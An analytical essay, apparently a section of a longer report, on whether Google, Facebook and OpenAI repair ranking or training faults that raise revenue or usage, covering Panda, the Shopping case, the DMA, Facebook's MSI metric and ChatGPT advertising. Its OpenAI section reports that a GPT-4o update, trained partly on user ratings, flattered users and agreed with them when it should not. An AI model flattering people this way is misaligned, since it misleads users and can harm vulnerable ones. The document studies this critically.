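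Users also have to notice a fault for the search engine to have a commercial reason to repair it. Hagiu and Jullien show that if users can't observe how accurate an intermediary is, it can't credibly promise to be better than random, because once people have decided to use it, it can send more of them to the wrong store without losing anyone. Sensible users will expect this, so the intermediary would do better to commit publicly to a level of accuracy that users can check.

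Burguet and colleagues think a search engine's reputation can partly replace such a commitment, because people learn from their own searches, their friends and the news. But users can't fully judge a search engine without knowing which results it could have shown them. Most people will never find out that a better page is missing, so s is close to zero for that fault, and even a tiny loss of advertising revenue is enough to block the repair.

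## Have Google's ranking corrections favoured its own business?

Most of Google's ranking changes are too small for outsiders to study. But a few took so much traffic from particular groups of websites that the owners complained and regulators investigated. The resulting evidence shows who gained and who lost from these corrections, and occasionally what Google knew when it made them.

### Panda and the content farms

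By 2010, companies known as content farms were publishing thousands of cheap articles a day on whatever people were searching for. Many earned money through AdSense, Google's service for placing advertisements on other websites and sharing the revenue with them. Google therefore made money when it sent searchers to poor articles that carried its advertisements, and some critics suspected that this was why such articles ranked so well. In January 2011 Matt Cutts, who led Google's work against spam, denied on the company's blog that carrying its advertisements improved a site's ranking or protected it from penalties.

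A month later Google released Panda, a change that noticeably affected 11.8% of its US queries. Cutts and Amit Singhal, who was in charge of ranking, explained the method to Wired. Google asked raters questions about websites, such as whether they would trust the site with their credit card and whether it had too many advertisements. Engineers then built a classifier, a program that sorts sites into categories, to reproduce these judgements across the web.

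Google could check Panda against data that its engineers hadn't used to build it. Ten days before the release, it had published a Chrome extension that let people block sites from their search results. Panda demoted 84% of the several dozen sites that people blocked most. Sistrix, an SEO software company, estimated that two large content farms, Suite101 and Associated Content, each lost more than 90% of their visibility in Google's results.

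Google's accounts don't separate the cost of Panda from everything else that affected its advertising network that year, but they allow a rough estimate. Revenue from partner websites grew 23% in 2010, to $8.79 billion, and 18% in 2011, to $10.39 billion. If it had kept growing at the 2010 rate, it would have reached about $10.8 billion, so the shortfall was about $0.4 billion. Google passed on 68% of AdSense revenue from advertisements beside articles and kept 32%. If Panda caused the entire shortfall, it cost Google

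$0.4 billion × 0.32 ≈ $0.13 billion

or about 0.5% of the $26.1 billion that Google earned on its own sites in 2011.

This estimate is probably too high. Someone who no longer landed on a content farm went to another page, which may also have carried Google's advertisements. Advertisers could also spend the money they saved on search advertisements, where Google shares nothing with a publisher. Growth might have slowed even without Panda, but if it would have sped up, the estimate is too low.

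Google may have earned the money back. In its 2020 experiment, each IS point was worth 0.66% to 0.99% of search revenue. If the same was true in 2011, Panda would have had to raise IS by 0.5 to 0.75 points to pay for itself, or by an average of about 4 to 6 points on the queries it affected. That is a large gain for one change, but the required gain would be smaller if Panda cost less than $0.13 billion.

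Google also had a competitive reason to act, because it risked losing users if it left this fault alone. Technology writers had spent January complaining that Google's results were full of junk, and at the end of the month Blekko, a small rival, banned eHow and other content farms from its own results.

Panda shows that being a partner in Google's advertising network didn't protect a site from demotion. Nobody knows whether Panda reduced Google's total revenue, so it doesn't show that Google would accept a large loss of revenue to correct its rankings.

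### Google Shopping

Panda also tended to demote price comparison sites, which list offers from many shops and have little original text. Google had its own comparison service, launched as Froogle and later renamed Google Shopping.

In June 2017 the European Commission, which enforces the European Union's competition law, fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own comparison shopping service. The Commission objected to the combination of two practices. Google showed its own comparison results in a box with pictures at or near the top of the page, while it ranked rival services with its ordinary formula, in which Panda and another algorithm pushed them down. Google's own service wasn't subject to that formula, so the algorithms couldn't demote it.

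The Commission analysed about 1.7 billion queries and found that even the highest-ranked rival appeared, on average, only on the fourth page of results. The ten results on the first page received about 95% of the clicks on organic results, and the top result on the second page received about 1%. After the demotions, some rivals suddenly lost 85% of their traffic from Google in the United Kingdom, up to 92% in Germany and 80% in France. Over the period of the abuse, traffic to Google's service grew 45-fold in the United Kingdom, 35-fold in Germany and 19-fold in France.

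The Commission also had evidence about Google's reasons. A 2006 internal document said that Froogle, Google's comparison service, "simply doesn't work". In 2008, after the service had failed to attract enough users, Google began giving it special placement.

Google replied that people usually prefer links that take them straight to a product over links to sites where they have to search again. It blamed Amazon and eBay for the decline of comparison sites, and said its own service had grown because people found it useful.

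Google's reply is a reasonable defence of the demotion, since someone who wants a kettle may well be annoyed if the search results only lead to more pages of links. But it doesn't explain why Google's own page of links should be exempt. Google argued in court that it produced its product results with different data and technology. That explains how the exemption came about, but a company that wanted to treat everyone equally could have found another way to hold its own service to the same standard.

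The EU's General Court upheld the fine in 2021, and the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dismissed Google's final appeal on 10 September 2024. It said that a dominant company doesn't break the law merely by treating its own products better than its rivals'. Google's conduct was illegal because of the circumstances, including how much traffic comparison sites got from Google, how hard that traffic was to replace, and how few users look beyond the first results.

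Google had argued that the Commission should have worked out how much traffic the rivals would have received without the abuse. The courts held that the Commission didn't always have to do this. The Commission didn't claim that the demotion was illegal on its own, so the falls of 80% to 92% combine any traffic the rivals deserved to lose with any they lost because Google treated them unequally.

### The American investigations

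The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, had looked at similar complaints and reached a different conclusion. In January 2013 its commissioners voted unanimously to close the search-bias part of their inquiry. They found that Google had introduced its own specialised results mainly to improve its product, and that any harm to rivals was incidental. Some specialised sites had lost their positions, but the changes responsible could also plausibly be seen as improvements in quality.

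An August 2012 memo by FTC staff gives an account less favourable to Google. The agency accidentally released about half of it, and the Wall Street Journal published those pages in 2015. According to the memo, Google first wanted to demote all comparison shopping sites. Its raters disliked the results, so Google settled for a milder rule that limited how many such sites could appear near the top. Google also used its rivals' rankings to position its own product results, which it could place above a comparison site that its software classed as relevant to the query.

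The raters therefore did some of what a good correction loop needs, by giving Google a reason to abandon a version of the change that suited its business but made the results worse. They didn't stop Google from launching a milder version, and they couldn't ensure that Google's own service competed on equal terms.

The staff still advised the commissioners not to sue over the ranking of specialised sites, though they recommended suing over other conduct. They thought that Google had harmed many rivals while also trying to give people the best results, and that a court would have struggled to separate the two.

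In a suit filed alongside the Justice Department's United States v. Google, a group of states led by Colorado alleged that Google had limited the visibility of specialised sites such as Yelp and Expedia to protect its monopoly in general search. Judge Amit Mehta rejected this claim in August 2023, a month before the trial, because the states relied on an expert's opinion and had no real evidence that Google's conduct harmed competition between general search engines.

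Mehta didn't have to decide in this ruling whether Google's results favoured its own services, although the ruling is sometimes taken to clear Google of bias. Yelp could lose a lot of visitors because of a biased results page without it becoming any harder for Bing to compete with Google. The European case concerned harm to the comparison sites themselves, so the two decisions are compatible.

### A ban on self-preferencing

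Seven years passed between the Commission's first Shopping decision and the end of Google's appeals. In the meantime, the EU adopted the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which bars very large platforms, called gatekeepers, from ranking their own services more favourably than similar services from other companies. Google had to comply from March 2024.

On 23 July 2026 the European Commission found that Google had broken this rule and fined it €460 million. It also fined Google separately over its app store. The Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), which covers both fines, lists shopping, hotels, transport and sports among the results Google favoured. Google placed these results at the top of the page or gave them pictures and filters that rivals couldn't have.

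To reach this finding, the Commission asked whether Google offered a service distinct from its search engine, whether other companies offered similar services that appeared in the results, and whether Google gave its own more prominence. It answered yes to all three questions for nine services, according to PPC Land's *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (2026). One was a set of games, including solitaire, which people can play on the results page. Google argued that a search engine can answer a query in any format, and that a separate service exists only if people use it for a different purpose. The Commission replied that it judged purpose by what a feature does, regardless of what users think they are doing.

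The Commission didn't have to show that anyone had been harmed. This makes the rule much easier to enforce than competition law, but it also makes a breach weaker evidence of bad ranking. Someone who searches for "play solitaire" may be happy to find Google's game at the top of the page, even though Google is favouring its own service by putting it there.

Google could comply by giving similar services the same prominence as its own or by removing its own. On 8 September it redesigned its European results. One specialised search engine now appears at the top, followed by two more with fewer details. Below them is a row of individual businesses, such as hotels and airlines, without the live prices that Google used to show. Google called this the largest reduction in quality in its search engine's history, according to Foo's *Google warns of lower quality as it revamps Europe search results*.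 Nick Fox, who was head of product for Search during the 2019 dispute over targets and is now a senior vice-president, said the changes favoured "online intermediaries at the expense of local businesses".

Google said it tested the new pages on millions of Europeans and found high dissatisfaction, because people had to retype their queries to find what they wanted. It also said earlier changes under the DMA had cut free, direct booking traffic to European businesses by 30%. The claims are plausible, since a hotel search without prices is less convenient. But as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Google made EU search worse, and announced it*, every figure comes from Google, which has an interest in making the law look harmful.

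Search Engine Roundtable found it odd that Google treated extra searches and lost visits to hotel websites as signs of lower quality, since AI Overviews and AI Mode also lead people to search more and visit fewer websites. Google tells investors that the growth in queries from these features is good news.

Google could be right both times. It can presumably distinguish many failed queries from follow-up questions in its own records, but outsiders cannot check. IS scores for the old and new European pages would be more informative, especially if Google also published the scores for AI Overviews.

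The dispute over AI answers is unresolved. When the Commission announced the fine, it said it was discussing with Google how the decision's principles should apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode.

### The site reputation rule

Google's most disputed recent correction concerns websites that let third parties pay to publish pages that benefit from the site's reputation. It is unrelated to Google's own shopping or hotel results.

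A well-known newspaper tends to rank highly because many other sites link to it and readers trust it. A page of discount codes on the newspaper's site can inherit some of this standing, even if another company wrote it without involving the newspaper's journalists. A site's reputation is a proxy for the quality of its pages, and it stops working as one once other companies can pay to publish on the site. The SEO industry calls this practice parasite SEO.

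In March 2024, Google introduced a rule against site reputation abuse, in which a site such as a newspaper hosts third-party content to exploit the site's search ranking. It widened the rule that November to apply however closely the site supervised the content. Google enforces the rule mainly through manual actions, in which a human reviewer demotes the offending part of a site. The owner can remove the content and ask for a reconsideration, but Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) warns that moving it to another folder may look like an attempt to get around the rule and lead to broader penalties.

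Publishers complained that Google was punishing an ordinary way of funding journalism. News organisations have long earned money from sponsored sections and from product reviews that earn them a commission on sales. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* that a manual demotion could remove such a section from search almost overnight.

On 13 November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation under the DMA, which also requires gatekeepers to give businesses fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access. It said the rule appeared to affect "a common and legitimate way" for publishers to make money (JURIST, *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy*, 2025). It asked publishers for evidence of lost traffic and revenue and hoped to finish within 12 months (SBC News, *Google hit with EU probe over suspected demoting of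 news sites*, 2025). Google called the investigation misguided and said the rule protected people from deceptive practices.

Google conceded before the Commission reached a decision. Since 30 August 2026, its manual actions under the rule have not affected searches made in the European Economic Area (the EU countries, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) says that its systems may instead separate the offending section from the rest of the site, so that over time it ranks on its own merits. The manual actions still apply elsewhere, so the same page can rank lower in Boston than in Berlin.

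Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman welcomed the "repeal" of a policy that had "unfairly penalised publishers" and said the Commission would monitor the new one. As of December 2026, the Commission has not announced a finding that the old policy broke the law. Google still says that too broad a reading of the DMA could stop it from dealing with real threats to its results.

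The two sides may disagree less in practice than in public. *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30* (Rijo, 2026) explains that a demotion pushes a page below where it would otherwise rank, while separation removes the borrowed reputation that had raised its ranking. Suppose a page of discount codes would score 30 on its own and gains 40 from the newspaper's reputation. (The numbers are invented.) Separation lowers its score from 70 to 30. If the page needs 60 to appear among the first results, most users would see no difference between separation and a penalty that lowered the score to 10.

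Separation is also the more precise correction, because it removes only the part of the score that was wrong. If the page is good enough to rank without help, people can still find it. But separation is a weak deterrent, because a publisher who risks only the borrowed 40 points has nothing to lose by trying. The risk of losing a further 20 might dissuade them. How much this matters depends on how often and how quickly Google's systems detect the practice, and Google has said only that the separation "may" happen "over time".

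Nobody has produced evidence that Google adopted the rule to make money. The rule could benefit Google commercially, because a newspaper's page of discount codes competes with Google's advertisers for people who are about to buy something. But it would also make sense for a search engine with no advertisements.

### Why a demotion reveals so little about motive

A single demotion can help both users and Google. If Google removes a useless comparison page from the results for "kettle", the person searching saves time and may click on an advertisement instead. Whether people see this as a repair or as Google getting rid of a rival will depend on whether they already trust the company.

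The demotion by itself is only weak evidence that Google puts revenue first. Suppose we think Google is equally likely to choose its ranking changes for users or for revenue, and that the chance it would demote comparison sites is 80% in the first case and 95% in the second. Learning of the demotion then raises the probability that Google chose it for revenue from 50% to only 54% (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80)).

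Suppose instead we learn that Google exempted its own, similar service. If the chance of this is 10% when Google is aiming to help users and 70% when it is aiming for revenue, the probability that it is aiming for revenue rises from 50% to 88% (0.70 / (0.70 + 0.10)). These numbers are invented, and someone who finds Google's technical explanation convincing would raise the 10%. But the exemption is much stronger evidence than the demotion, because a company that cared only about users would have less reason for it.

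Google has sometimes applied its rules to itself. In March 2011 it bought BeatThatQuote, a British price comparison site, and promptly penalised it for manipulating links. In January 2012, after a marketing campaign had paid bloggers to promote Chrome, Google lowered the ranking of the browser's own download page for at least 60 days. These penalties count in Google's favour, but Google lost little by them. Bloggers and SEO specialists had drawn attention to both cases, the penalties were temporary, and Google had many other ways to promote a browser. The exemption for its shopping service lasted for years and involved far more money.

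*Does Google Content Degrade Google Search?* (2015), by Luca, Wu and colleagues, tested for bias by comparing two versions of Google's box of local businesses. Some people saw the usual box, which relied on Google's own reviews. Others saw a box of the results that Google's organic ranking placed highest from across the web, including Yelp. People clicked more often on the second version. This suggests that Google was passing over results that its own formula ranked higher and users preferred. However, Yelp sponsored the research and employed some of the authors. Clicks are also an imperfect measure, since a person who reads an address in Google's box may not need to click.

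The most direct evidence would be a record of Google rejecting a good ranking correction because it would reduce revenue. The closest example in the 2019 emails is the request to undo Chrome's address-bar change, which didn't affect how web pages rank. Revenue could influence the ranking without leaving such a record, because ranking engineers reportedly don't see revenue figures and managers can move staff off a project instead of rejecting a correction.

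Google's launch records could still help show whether revenue influences which ranking repairs it makes. About 20% of queries carry advertisements. If revenue plays no part, roughly 20% of the changes that raised IS but never launched should concern those queries, as long as Google tests and launches changes in the same way for queries with and without advertisements. A share of 50% would need explaining, but revenue might not be the reason, because commercial queries attract more spam and changes to them may fail for other reasons. An auditor could allow for this by comparing repairs with similar gains in IS and similar computing costs. The auditor would also need a list of projects that lost their staff before anyone ran an experiment, which Google may never have kept.

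## What happened when Facebook and OpenAI repaired metrics that drove their growth?

Facebook staff tested a repair to the company's ranking, found that it reduced false content and proposed applying it more widely, but the chief executive didn't want to if it would reduce engagement much. This account comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed in 2021. There is no similar record for Google. Haugen was making a case against Facebook, so the documents are no more representative than the exhibits in Google's trial.

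### Meaningful social interactions

In 2017 people were commenting on, liking and resharing Facebook posts less than before, and individuals had been making fewer original posts for years. Staff never worked out exactly why, but they suspected that video and other professional content was partly responsible. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed, the stream of posts people see when they open Facebook, would favour interaction with friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passive viewing was bad for people's well-being, and said he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

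In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found a less public reason for the change in the documents, which was that Facebook feared people might eventually stop using the site if engagement kept falling. The change was itself a repair, because Facebook thought it had been giving too much weight to an older proxy, the time people spent on the site. The company also expected to benefit from it.

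Facebook called its new metric "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). A like earned a post 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a substantial comment or reshare earned 30. Facebook then adjusted the points for how well the people knew each other, multiplying by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers. The News Feed software predicted how likely each post was to produce these interactions and ranked posts accordingly.

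Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that Facebook chose the weights in little more than a month. It asked more than 69,000 people in five countries what kinds of feedback they found meaningful. It also used experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments to predict how many more posts people would write in response. The weights therefore reflected both what people valued and what would get them to post more. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, noted that the document describing this work didn't mention asking people about the content of the posts or comments.

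This matters because a furious comment earned as many points as a kind one. Suppose that a holiday photo gets 100 likes, for 100 points. An article about immigration gets 20 likes, 10 angry reactions and 10 long comments, for 20 + 50 + 300 = 370 points. Even if everyone responding to the article was a stranger, it would score 111, and still beat a photo whose likes from friends counted in full. (The posts are invented.)

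### What the researchers found

The change worked by the usual business measures. The decline in comments slowed, and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users in summer 2018, many said the quality of their feeds had fallen.

That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that its new formula rewarded divisive articles. One BuzzFeed post about things white people say had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti had a commercial interest in changing the formula because BuzzFeed depended on traffic from Facebook. But an internal analysis that November supported his complaint. Links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they attracted more negative comments, and the problem extended to many other publishers.

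Political parties told Facebook that they had adapted too. The social media team of one Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. The team was judging its own behaviour and may have wanted to blame Facebook for it. But Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints in Spain, Taiwan and India, and in 2019 its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. NewsWhip, an outside company that tracks social media, found about 14 months after the change that angry reactions dominated many pages, according to Nieman Lab.

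Facebook's own staff therefore found the fault, with help from people who were exploiting it. They also found that some of their existing defences didn't work. When the software classified a post as harmful, it could halve the post's score, which was enough to push an average post, with a score of a few hundred, far down the feed. But scores had no upper limit, and a few posts reached a billion, so even half their score was enough to put them at the top of the feed.

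### The angry reaction

In the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, Merrill and Oremus (2021) traced one repair through the documents. In 2017 Facebook gave every emoji reaction five times the weight of a like, and a staff member warned at the time that this might favour controversial posts. Facebook cut the weight to four times that of a like in 2018. In July 2019 staff proposed counting the angry reaction and some others as ordinary likes, or not at all, but at the last minute Facebook dropped a plan to do this worldwide. It rejected a similar proposal later that year.

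In 2020 Facebook cut the ranking weight of all reactions to 1.5, and that September it cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. Its data scientists found that people then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and used Facebook as much as before.

Merrill and Oremus concluded that there had been no trade-off. This goes slightly too far, because the last cut only lowered the angry reaction's weight from 1.5 to zero, and the result doesn't show whether the earlier cuts involved a trade-off. But any trade-off was probably small. People clicked the angry reaction about 429 million times a week, compared with 11 billion clicks on "love" and 63 billion likes. At five points per reaction and one per like, "love" would have earned 55 billion points a week, likes 63 billion and anger 2.1 billion, which is less than 2% of the total from these three sources.

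If so, Facebook put off for more than a year a repair that would have reduced engagement only slightly, so lost engagement can't fully explain the delay. The staff member who recorded the decision in 2019 wrote that "the voice of caution won out by not trying to distinguish different reaction types". Facebook may have feared appearing to decide which emotions were acceptable. According to Metz, when the team finally chose between a weight of 0 and 0.5, it asked the communications department which would be easier to defend in public.

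### Zuckerberg and the reshare boost

Another repair concerned what Facebook called "downstream MSI". When the software decided whether to show someone a post, it considered how that person might respond, and also how other people might respond if the post travelled further along a chain of reshares. Suppose that a false story about a vaccine is worth 2 points for your own likely response and 8 for the responses of people further along. It will beat a friend's news that is worth 5 points to you and has no prospect of spreading. Without the downstream points, your friend wins. (These numbers are invented.)

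In early tests, false content spread less when Facebook reduced the downstream part for posts about civic matters and health. Facebook made this change in the spring of 2020. In April Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, briefed Zuckerberg on a proposal to extend it to other subjects. She told colleagues that "Mark doesn’t think we could go broad". He was open to testing, she wrote, but "We wouldn’t launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

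Under this condition, a repair to a ranking based on MSI had to leave MSI roughly intact. Any change that removed points the software was using to raise MSI would have had difficulty meeting it, much as a fix for the Bing bug would have looked terrible if judged by queries. The condition is also stricter than a company's decision to give up some revenue for quality, because no improvement in the feed could make up for a material loss of MSI. Zuckerberg may have been more flexible than Stepanov's summary of the meeting suggests, and the word "material" allowed a small loss.

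The repair for civic and health posts worked only if the software could recognise them, which it often couldn't in many of the countries where Facebook feared violence. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal document, describes a month-long test of removing the downstream part for all subjects in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States. The test also covered two ways of slowing or demoting reshares. Each of the three changes would reach 1% of users, with another 1% as a comparison group. The team planned to judge the results by the amount of inflammatory and false content, but also by "core growth metrics like MSI and Sessions".

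In August 2021, 16 months after Stepanov's briefing, Facebook announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, told the Wall Street Journal that the drawbacks of engagement metrics now outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects like politics. By then, Facebook had faced months of criticism over its role in the January riot at the US Capitol.

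Facebook later reduced the visibility of news and political content much more broadly. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) describes the concern that this makes people less resistant to misinformation, since those who see more news tend to know more and hold fewer false beliefs. Removing the downstream points would have been more precise, because accurate reporting could still have reached people who wanted it.

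### Facebook's reply

Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice-president of global affairs, called the Wall Street Journal's account of the company's motives "egregiously false". *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (Clegg, 2021) argued that research always produces some ideas whose drawbacks outweigh their benefits, and that rejecting these doesn't mean ignoring the research. Clegg added that it would be more worrying if Facebook did no such research.

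This is reasonable as a general point. Resharing also spreads charity appeals and useful health advice, and someone has to weigh these against the harm. But Clegg didn't say how large the drawbacks of the wider repair would have been or what it would have achieved, and the only drawback in Stepanov's summary was a loss of MSI.

An internal Facebook memo, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, defended the company differently, arguing that a ranking change on one platform can't explain political division in general. It pointed out that polarisation in the United States began rising decades before social media, and that polarisation has fallen in some countries where social media is popular. The memo may well be right, but a metric can reward angry posts without being the main cause of a country's divisions.

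Facebook sometimes held back repairs for political reasons, which is a better objection to the commercial explanation. Gizmodo quotes a document whose author attributed the concerns about one fix to expected accusations of bias from "certain political entities". According to another disclosed Facebook document, staff from the Public Policy department usually reviewed major ranking changes. Fear of politicians could explain the delay over angry reactions better than fear of losing users. It explains Stepanov's memo less well, because the condition she reported was about MSI.

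### How user ratings entered ChatGPT's training

OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT in April 2025, but repaired the worst of it within days. The problem was sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter people or agree with them when it shouldn't.

After a language model has learned from a large body of text, OpenAI trains it on examples of good responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, which stand for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

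Thumbs ratings were sensible to measure because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also give a thumbs-up to answers that flatter them. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the older signals and 0.6 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 10% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.78 to 0.63. Engineers then consider two changes that would each raise the share of user ratings by 20 percentage points. With either change alone, the honest answer still scores higher, 0.74 to 0.69, so testing the changes separately would not reveal a problem. With both, user ratings make up half the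 total, and the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.70.

### Why the tests looked good

Before its release, OpenAI's new model generally looked good in offline evaluations, which are standard sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics and coding. Safety evaluations dealt mainly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of the tests OpenAI ran before each launch measured sycophancy, although its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it.

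OpenAI also tested the model in a live experiment with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. OpenAI measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things. Since it had just trained the model to earn good ratings, a good result was likely whether or not the answers had improved. Google takes a similar risk when it trains ranking models on its raters' judgements and tests them with the same kind of judgements.

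Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. Four of them said that people who tried a new version of ChatGPT, known internally as HH, were more likely to come back each day. The product team had come to treat the rate at which people returned as an important measure.

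This is close to sessions per user, the measure that Kohavi and colleagues chose for Bing. It makes sense for a search engine, which people mostly use to get something done, but less for a chatbot that can keep people company, since someone may return every day because it flatters them.

The only warning came from people who talked to the model. Before each launch, experienced OpenAI staff try the model in what the company calls a "vibe check", and some of them said that HH felt slightly off. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user, and started a discussion channel about sycophancy. OpenAI gives a milder account, in which testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. In both accounts, OpenAI chose its measurements over a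 few people's impressions.

### The rollback, and what it left in place

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Users immediately complained about the model's flattery. One who jokingly proposed a café for soggy cereal got a reply saying the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the model was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

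OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But that measure may miss the problem, because people who return every day to a flattering chatbot may stay satisfied for a long time. In its second account, published on 2 May, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and treat problems such as deception and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". This rule addresses the mistake directly, though someone still has to apply it when a launch is due.

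The version that OpenAI restored, known as GG, was also rather sycophantic. It was more balanced than HH, as OpenAI said, but chief executive Sam Altman had already publicly admitted that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't go back further because GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. GG remained the default until August, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which was less validating and challenged delusions.

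Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. We can't tell from these cases how many of the people would have become ill anyway. OpenAI later estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users, but some of them would show the same signs if they had never used a chatbot.

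A study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) is more relevant to the choice of metric. Researchers surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month, and found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because lonely people use chatbots more. Either way, a rise in use isn't good evidence that people are better off.

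### Usage targets after GPT-5

In October 2025 psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT group also found a significant improvement in simulated crises. These tests are more than a year old, so they are weak evidence of how much OpenAI's current models flatter people.

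Some users found GPT-5 cold. In the same month, Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" because OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and the safer model wasn't connecting with people. An attached memo set a goal to increase daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

The episode clearly parallels Google's code yellow, and the evidence has the same limits. The memo shows that managers wanted more users, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't report that anyone made the default model more flattering to attract them. OpenAI did let people choose a friendlier personality. Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company aimed for "healthy engagement" and paid attention to whether people returned because this showed that they found ChatGPT useful. Google's search team could also have treated queries as a sign that people found Search useful.

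### Advertising in ChatGPT

In February 2026 OpenAI began showing ads to people who use ChatGPT for free or pay for Go, its cheap subscription. OpenAI says the ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, a principle it calls "answer independence". People on the free tier can turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages a day.

OpenAI's advertising revenue was running at $1 billion a year at the end of August, according to the company's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The annual rate was $2 billion before the holiday shopping season and $3 billion by early December, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The $3 billion rate followed a spike on Cyber Monday and may not last.

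OpenAI runs ChatGPT's advertising system separately from the model that writes the reply, so a failure in the advertising system doesn't delay the answer. Software turns the conversation into search queries to find possible advertisements, and a language model selects candidates (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System*, 2026). An auction follows (Osmundson, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, 2026).

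Like Google's separation of search and ads, this protects against advertisers paying for a better place in the answer. But the people who train the model and the people who sell ads can still share a target for daily users. OpenAI also still has an incentive to prolong conversations, since longer ones give it more chances to show ads.

In March 2026 OpenAI reported that advertisements had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the ads. The test was less than two months old, and Google's research on ads blindness typically needed about three months. Trust is also a poor guide to faults that people can't see, and flattering users may increase their trust in ChatGPT. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* notes that users can't check whether someone has adjusted a model to favour one product over another.

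### Did faults that raised usage last longer?

If growth targets shape repairs, companies would fix faults that drive people away faster than faults that bring them back. Facebook's handling of one metric, MSI, allows a comparison. In April 2018, Facebook found that ranking by MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India. By the end of September, it was mixing MSI with more video in 11 countries.

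| Fault | Effect on usage | Staff raise the problem | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSI loses Android users in India | Lowers it | April 2018 | Mixed ranking in 11 countries by September 2018 |
| Extra weight for angry reactions | Little or none | Proposal to remove it in July 2019 | Weight of zero in September 2020 |
| Reshare boost outside civic and health posts | Expected to raise it | April 2020 | Wider tests for political posts in August 2021 |
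| Strong flattery in HH | Raises it | Before release in April 2025 | Rollback began three days after release |
| Milder flattery in GG | Probably raises it | April 2025 | New model in August 2025 |

The table partly supports the prediction. Facebook took about five months to act on the fault that lost it users, 14 months to remove the weight on angry reactions, and at least 16 to begin changing the reshare boost for political posts. But HH is a clear exception, because OpenAI withdrew it almost at once even though it raised usage in tests. HH was embarrassing, and anyone could see the problem by asking it a silly question. The milder version, whose individual answers might seem merely friendly, stayed for months.

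Whether a company corrects a fault therefore seems to depend at least as much on how easily people can see the fault as on its effect on usage. Someone reading an angry post on Facebook couldn't tell that a formula had put it there in place of a friend's photo. Search users likewise rarely know which better page they have missed. When a fault is obvious, as with the content farms in 2011, even a company with something to lose from fixing it may act within weeks.

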